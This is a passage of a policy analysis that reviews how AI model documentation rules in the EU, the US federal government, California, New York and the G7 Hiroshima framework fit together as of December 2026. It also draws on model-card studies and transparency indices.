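In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) looked for a connection between how well a model is documented and how many people use it. They studied Hugging Face, the largest open repository of AI models. In December 2025 it held about 2.3 million models, a third of which had no model card. Bajcsy and Keyrouz downloaded the 1.58 million available cards and compared them with the templates in NIST's 2025 outline.

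They first checked small samples of model cards for headings resembling those in the model template. By one measure, 54% of 39 very popular models had at least one, compared with 35% of 92 more typical models. They then ranked models by the number of words their cards shared with the templates and compared this with their rank by downloads. The correlation was 0.33 among the typical models and −0.04 among the most popular ones (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship).

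This is weak evidence that documentation increases use. Developers who put more work into a model may both write a better card and attract more users, and a card can share many words with a template without containing useful information. The word counts also look unreliable. Bajcsy and Keyrouz list 28 template words, including "available", "number" and "benchmarks", as appearing in none of the 1.58 million cards. That is hardly credible and suggests a text-processing error.

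The most frequent words in the cards they studied are "information" and "needed", which is more telling than they suggest. Hugging Face's standard template marks blank fields with the phrase "More Information Needed", so many of these cards are probably unfinished. If so, developers already have a common template, but many don't fill it in. A standard with so few mandatory fields could have the same problem.

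### Safety institutes and scientific panels

Recommendations 4 and 5 were about the knowledge that good standards need. NIST's project is an example of the work recommendation 4 called for, although one country leads it. For recommendation 5A, two international sources of scientific advice now exist. Independent experts write the International AI Safety Report with the backing of many governments, and full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Governments had planned the first full report and promised the panel before PAI published its recommendations, so neither is evidence of PAI's influence.

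The AI safety institutes have changed more than Howell and Ifayemi expected. In 2024 the British and American institutes could test a model only with its developer's consent, while the EU's AI Office had legal powers to obtain documents and evaluate models. The UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Commerce Department tasked it with guarding against foreign regulation that burdens American technology. That task fits poorly with PAI's hope that the institutes would help countries move towards common rules. But the US government still works on testing methods. In November 2026 a NIST body called CAISSI requested comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

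The US, the UK, the EU and eight other countries had announced a network of institutes in May 2024. It first met in San Francisco that November, and since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Howell and Ifayemi hoped that such a network might eventually lead to mutual recognition of evaluations. For that, they said, the institutes would need proper access to models, enough resources and powers to test them reliably, and an agreed basis for judging one another's work.

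The British and American institutes took a step in this direction in late 2024, when they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But each institute still has to do its own work in joint testing, and no government appears to have agreed to accept another's evaluation in place of its own.

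## Do the detailed rules written since 2024 fit together?

Howell and Ifayemi thought that frameworks could begin to conflict once governments wrote detailed rules. Governments have since written many, and a developer can still comply with all of them at once. But the rules cover different models and require different information for different readers, so the developer has to prepare several sets of documents.

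The forecast has also been tested under easier conditions than Howell and Ifayemi could have expected. Three months after they published, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the two frameworks that bound developers, and no general federal duty to document foundation models has replaced it.

### American rules after the revocation

Under an order of 2 June 2026, the federal government now relies on a voluntary arrangement in which it asks companies to share powerful new models with it before release, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. Officials and selected "trusted partners" can have up to 30 days of early access, according to 高's (2026) article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. The arrangement applies only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Which closed models it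 covers depends on their results on a classified benchmark of hacking and cyber-defence ability. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not published the framework it finalised in August.

Companies may be less free than the word "voluntary" suggests. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic take two models offline, and the analyst Jessica Ji told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a security risk. Whether or not it is voluntary, the arrangement gives officials access to a model without providing any documentation to downstream developers.

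State law requires more. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases such a model, giving the release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

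New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total, according to IRMI, an insurance-information publisher. The largest developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk-management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the act closer to California's law, but some differences remain. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and its Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Those rules could make the two states' requirements diverge again.

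A less prominent California law, AB 2013, has no compute threshold. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. Among other things, developers must disclose where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether they bought or licensed it.

Congress could still override these laws. A bipartisan House draft would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also displace them, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither draft had become law by early December 2026.

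### What the EU asks for, and who can read it

The EU added detail to its documentation rules in July 2025 with a Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code as a way to make compliance easier while other bodies write technical standards. Developers may sign the Code or show compliance by other means. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

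The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which combines the Act's two lists of required contents in a single record. It covers the developer and release dates, architecture and size, inputs and outputs, licences, intended uses, the training process, data, computation and energy. The form marks who is entitled to see each item: the AI Office, national authorities or downstream developers. The AI Office and national authorities see an item only when they ask for it, and national authorities ask through the AI Office. Downstream developers get the items marked for them without having to justify a request, and can ask for more.

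For example, the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model from the 2024 comparison would give the AI Office the parameter count to two significant figures, while a firm building an app on the model would see only a range of 100 to 500 billion. The AI Office could also learn that training used 1.5×10^13 tokens and 3.6×10^25 FLOP, but the app firm has no right to either number. The form also requires developers to name the unit in which they count data, which the Act's annex had left open. Developers can still choose different units, but the AI Office will know when they do.

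The public gets a separate summary of the training data, on a template the Commission published in the same month. Its three parts give general information, list the data sources, and describe how the developer processed the data. Developers give the amount of text in one of three broad bands, so the example model would appear as "more than 10 trillion tokens". They must name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. Small firms can list fewer domains. Developers need to give much less detail about privately licensed data.

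The template also covers the languages in the training data. A company planning a health-advice app for East Africa might find out whether the data included Swahili. It would still not learn how well the model answers medical questions in Swahili, because the template does not cover test results.

The safety and security chapter requires further documents for models with systemic risk. The developer writes a framework for managing severe risks and, before release, sends the AI Office a Model Report containing its evaluations and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Signatories publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two to 15 days, with the shortest for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

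The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began. It can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, just before enforcement started, OpenAI set out how its practices follow the Code.

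The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, now gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. According to the software vendor Aimperia's *Instant EU AI Act Compliance Tool*, the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the duties for general-purpose models.

PAI recommended that the EU make compatibility with other frameworks a key objective of these rules (recommendation 2B). The Act already required the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when organising the codes, so the idea did not depend on PAI. The resulting Code looks more like a faithful expansion of the Act's own lists than a text designed around other countries' rules. This is understandable because the Code's legal purpose is to show compliance with the Act, but it leaves most of the work of alignment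 to other governments.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 instead added detail to its Code of Conduct through a public questionnaire, the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as risk evaluation, security, transparency and labels for AI-generated content. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

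Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined the 24 reports available by late November 2025 for a Brookings study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They also collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten combined that with material on specific models, and one focused on its models. Some answered mainly with links to other documents, which can change after submission.

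Bogen and colleagues found that the open-ended questions let very different organisations take part but made their answers hard to compare. Many questions were about whether an organisation did something, and the answers often did not explain how. Companies described red-teaming without giving error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Organisations found the exercise useful for finding gaps in their own procedures, but it would be much less useful to an outsider trying to compare how well companies test their models.

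Version 2.0, launched in May 2026, deals with part of this. It separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to them. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. The wider membership suits a framework about organisational practice, but it also means many reports will contain nothing about training foundation models.

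The most direct measurement of how well the questionnaire fits EU rules is a June 2026 mapping by the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA). Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter report its results in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, a September 2026 article expressing their own views. The mapping found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 refer to matters covered by the Act or the Code of Practice, "with 58% of these having strong or partial alignment". If the 58% is a share of that 80%, the aligned questions make up about 46% of the questionnaire (0.80 × 0.58).

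That overlap is useful for a company that has already prepared its EU file, and Ségerie and Salter reasonably conclude that such a company can reuse much of the evidence. But the 46% combines strong and partial matches, so it depends on how generously CeSIA judged a partial match. The mapping also shows only how much of the questionnaire the EU's documentation covers, not how much of that documentation a HAIP report would supply. Bogen and colleagues struggled to compare companies' answers to the first version of the questionnaire, even though every organisation had the same questions. Matching questions across two frameworks therefore cannot make companies' answers comparable.

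The G7 has carried out only part of recommendation 2A. The questionnaire makes the Code of Conduct easier to monitor and brings it closer to EU rules, but it does not set a threshold for which models the Code covers or specify what a transparency report must contain.

### The example model under today's rules

Suppose the developer of the 3.6×10^25 FLOP model released it in the EU and California in autumn 2026 and signed the EU's Code of Practice. In October 2024 the developer had no legal duty to document the model. The table shows its position in December 2026.

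| Rule | Covered? | Artifact | Reader | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for all general-purpose models | Yes | Model Documentation Form | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Confidential |
| | Yes | Selected fields of the form | Downstream developers | Shared with them; publication optional |
| | Yes | Training-data summary | Anyone | Public |
| EU duties for systemic risk | Yes, above 10^25 | Safety framework, Model Report, incident reports | AI Office; national authorities for some incidents | Mostly confidential |
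| California SB 53 | No, below 10^26 | None | None | None |
| California AB 2013 | Yes, as generative AI | Training-data summary | Anyone | Public |
| New York RAISE Act | No, below 10^26 and not yet in force | None | None | None |
| US federal arrangement | Depends on a classified benchmark | Early access to the model, if covered | Government and trusted partners | Confidential |
| HAIP reporting framework | Voluntary | Answers to the questionnaire | Anyone | Public |

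The developer would need another 6.4×10^25 FLOP of training, nearly twice the compute of the original run, to reach the threshold in California's SB 53. Until then, the EU treats the model as one of the most capable in the world, but SB 53 does not cover it. The version trained on three times as many tokens, at 1.08×10^26 FLOP, would fall under both the EU rules and SB 53, and under New York's law from January.

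Training data is the only subject on which developers must publish similar documents in the EU and California. In 2024, Howell and Ifayemi used it as their main example of a difference. A developer could start with the EU template and add California's extra items, such as whether the data includes copyrighted works. Nobody appears to have designed the two summaries to fit together, and a shared template would still save work.

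### From identical to contradictory

The table places each pair of today's rules on Howell and Ifayemi's spectrum. The placements are judgements based on what a developer would have to do to follow both rules for the same model.

| Pair | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York | Close to identical | Same threshold and similar published documents, but separate filings and incident deadlines |
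| EU and the two states | Compatible, with separate documents | The EU file is mostly confidential, while the states require more publication |
| EU and HAIP | Compatible, with reusable evidence | EU documents mainly describe models; HAIP reports mainly describe organisations |
| The two states and HAIP | Compatible, with some reusable text | Both ask about risk management, but HAIP accepts much vaguer answers |
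| EU and US federal arrangement | Compatible, but impossible to compare | The US benchmark is secret |
| The two states and US federal arrangement | Compatible for now | The states want documents and Washington wants access |
| HAIP and US federal arrangement | Compatible, with little overlap | One is a public questionnaire and the other a confidential test |

None of these pairs is contradictory. They would come closest to contradiction if the US government classified the results of its tests on a model and the AI Office then asked the developer for all its evaluations. The developer could probably still satisfy the EU with its own tests, but European regulators would lack evidence available to American officials.

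Recommendation 1 was for governments to cooperate on thresholds, but the thresholds are no closer together than they were. The EU figure is still a tenth of the main American one. California and New York use the 10^26 figure from the revoked order, so there is some continuity within the United States, though the federal government has replaced that published number with a secret measure of cyber capability. A capability test may well be a better guide to danger than computation, which is only a rough indicator. However, outsiders cannot check a secret test, and other governments cannot align their rules with it.

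The absence of contradiction is stronger evidence that the rules fit together than it was in 2024, because the EU and state rules are now precise enough to conflict. The evidence is still early, since the Commission has had enforcement powers for four months and New York's law has not taken effect. The country most likely to write competing detailed national rules has also decided not to do so for now.

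### What developers disclose

More detailed rules have not yet made the leading developers open with the public. The best measurements come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Companies could submit their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information for six that did not.

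Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average company score of 41, although the paper gives 40. The average was 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall in the average exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers replaced some indicators and made others harder to satisfy. Participation is a clearer sign of that change, as the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

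Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the index for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Four of the six signed the whole of the EU's Code of Practice, which commits them to recording these facts for the AI Office. The index predates enforcement, so it cannot show how well they have done this. But under the Code, a company could give regulators a complete form and still score zero for basic information on the index.

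PAI has separately tracked disclosures about what happens after a model is released. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports from or about 13 providers. It covers four practices: sharing usage information, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, who wrote the report, divided these practices into 19 processes, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

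They rated "practice leaders" separately from everyone else. The leaders had made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on the other three practices. The rest had made limited progress on incidents and moderate progress on research and feedback. Their rating for usage information is unreliable because one summary lists it as "limited" and another as "moderate". The public now knows more about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but not how common serious incidents and other harms are. Providers measure environmental effects in different ways, which PAI sees as a reason for standards.

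These ratings measure progress against practices that PAI itself recommends, and PAI receives money from several AI developers. They are also less exact than the index's scores. Both still show that a few companies disclose far more than the others. A third study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), helps to explain why. It found that developers' own reporting on social impacts was sparse and had declined on bias and environmental effects. Its researchers learned in interviews that developers often give such disclosures low priority unless they help to sell a product or a regulation requires them. If this is right, developers will often leave optional fields in a common template empty.

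### One format for many readers

A more principled reason for companies to resist a common format is that readers want different information. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that investors need to know about financial risks, governments about effects on society, and civil-society groups about harm to people. Some readers care about a model, others about the whole system or the company behind it, so no single report can satisfy them all. For example, a benchmark score that helps a customer choose a model may be useless to an investor.

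Wallace works at PAI and Allison-Hope consults for it. Their article also promotes PAI's draft advice on corporate disclosure, so it is not an outside attack on PAI's case for alignment. Like PAI, they want standardised topics and formats, so that readers can compare companies and follow them over time.

The objection is convincing against a single document for everyone, but less so against a shared record from which a developer prepares several documents. With the EU's form, the developer already describes its model once, and each reader receives the relevant fields. A Japanese or American regulator could ask for the same fields in the same units but choose different readers. However, the form has no column for the general public, and the Code only encourages developers to consider publishing what they have recorded.

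Any such record would still leave some needs unmet. An investor who wants to know which director is responsible for AI risk will not find the name in a file about parameters and tokens. A HAIP report is a more natural place for it. The app company in East Africa needs results from tests in Swahili, but neither the EU's form nor the HAIP questionnaire requires a developer to give it those results.
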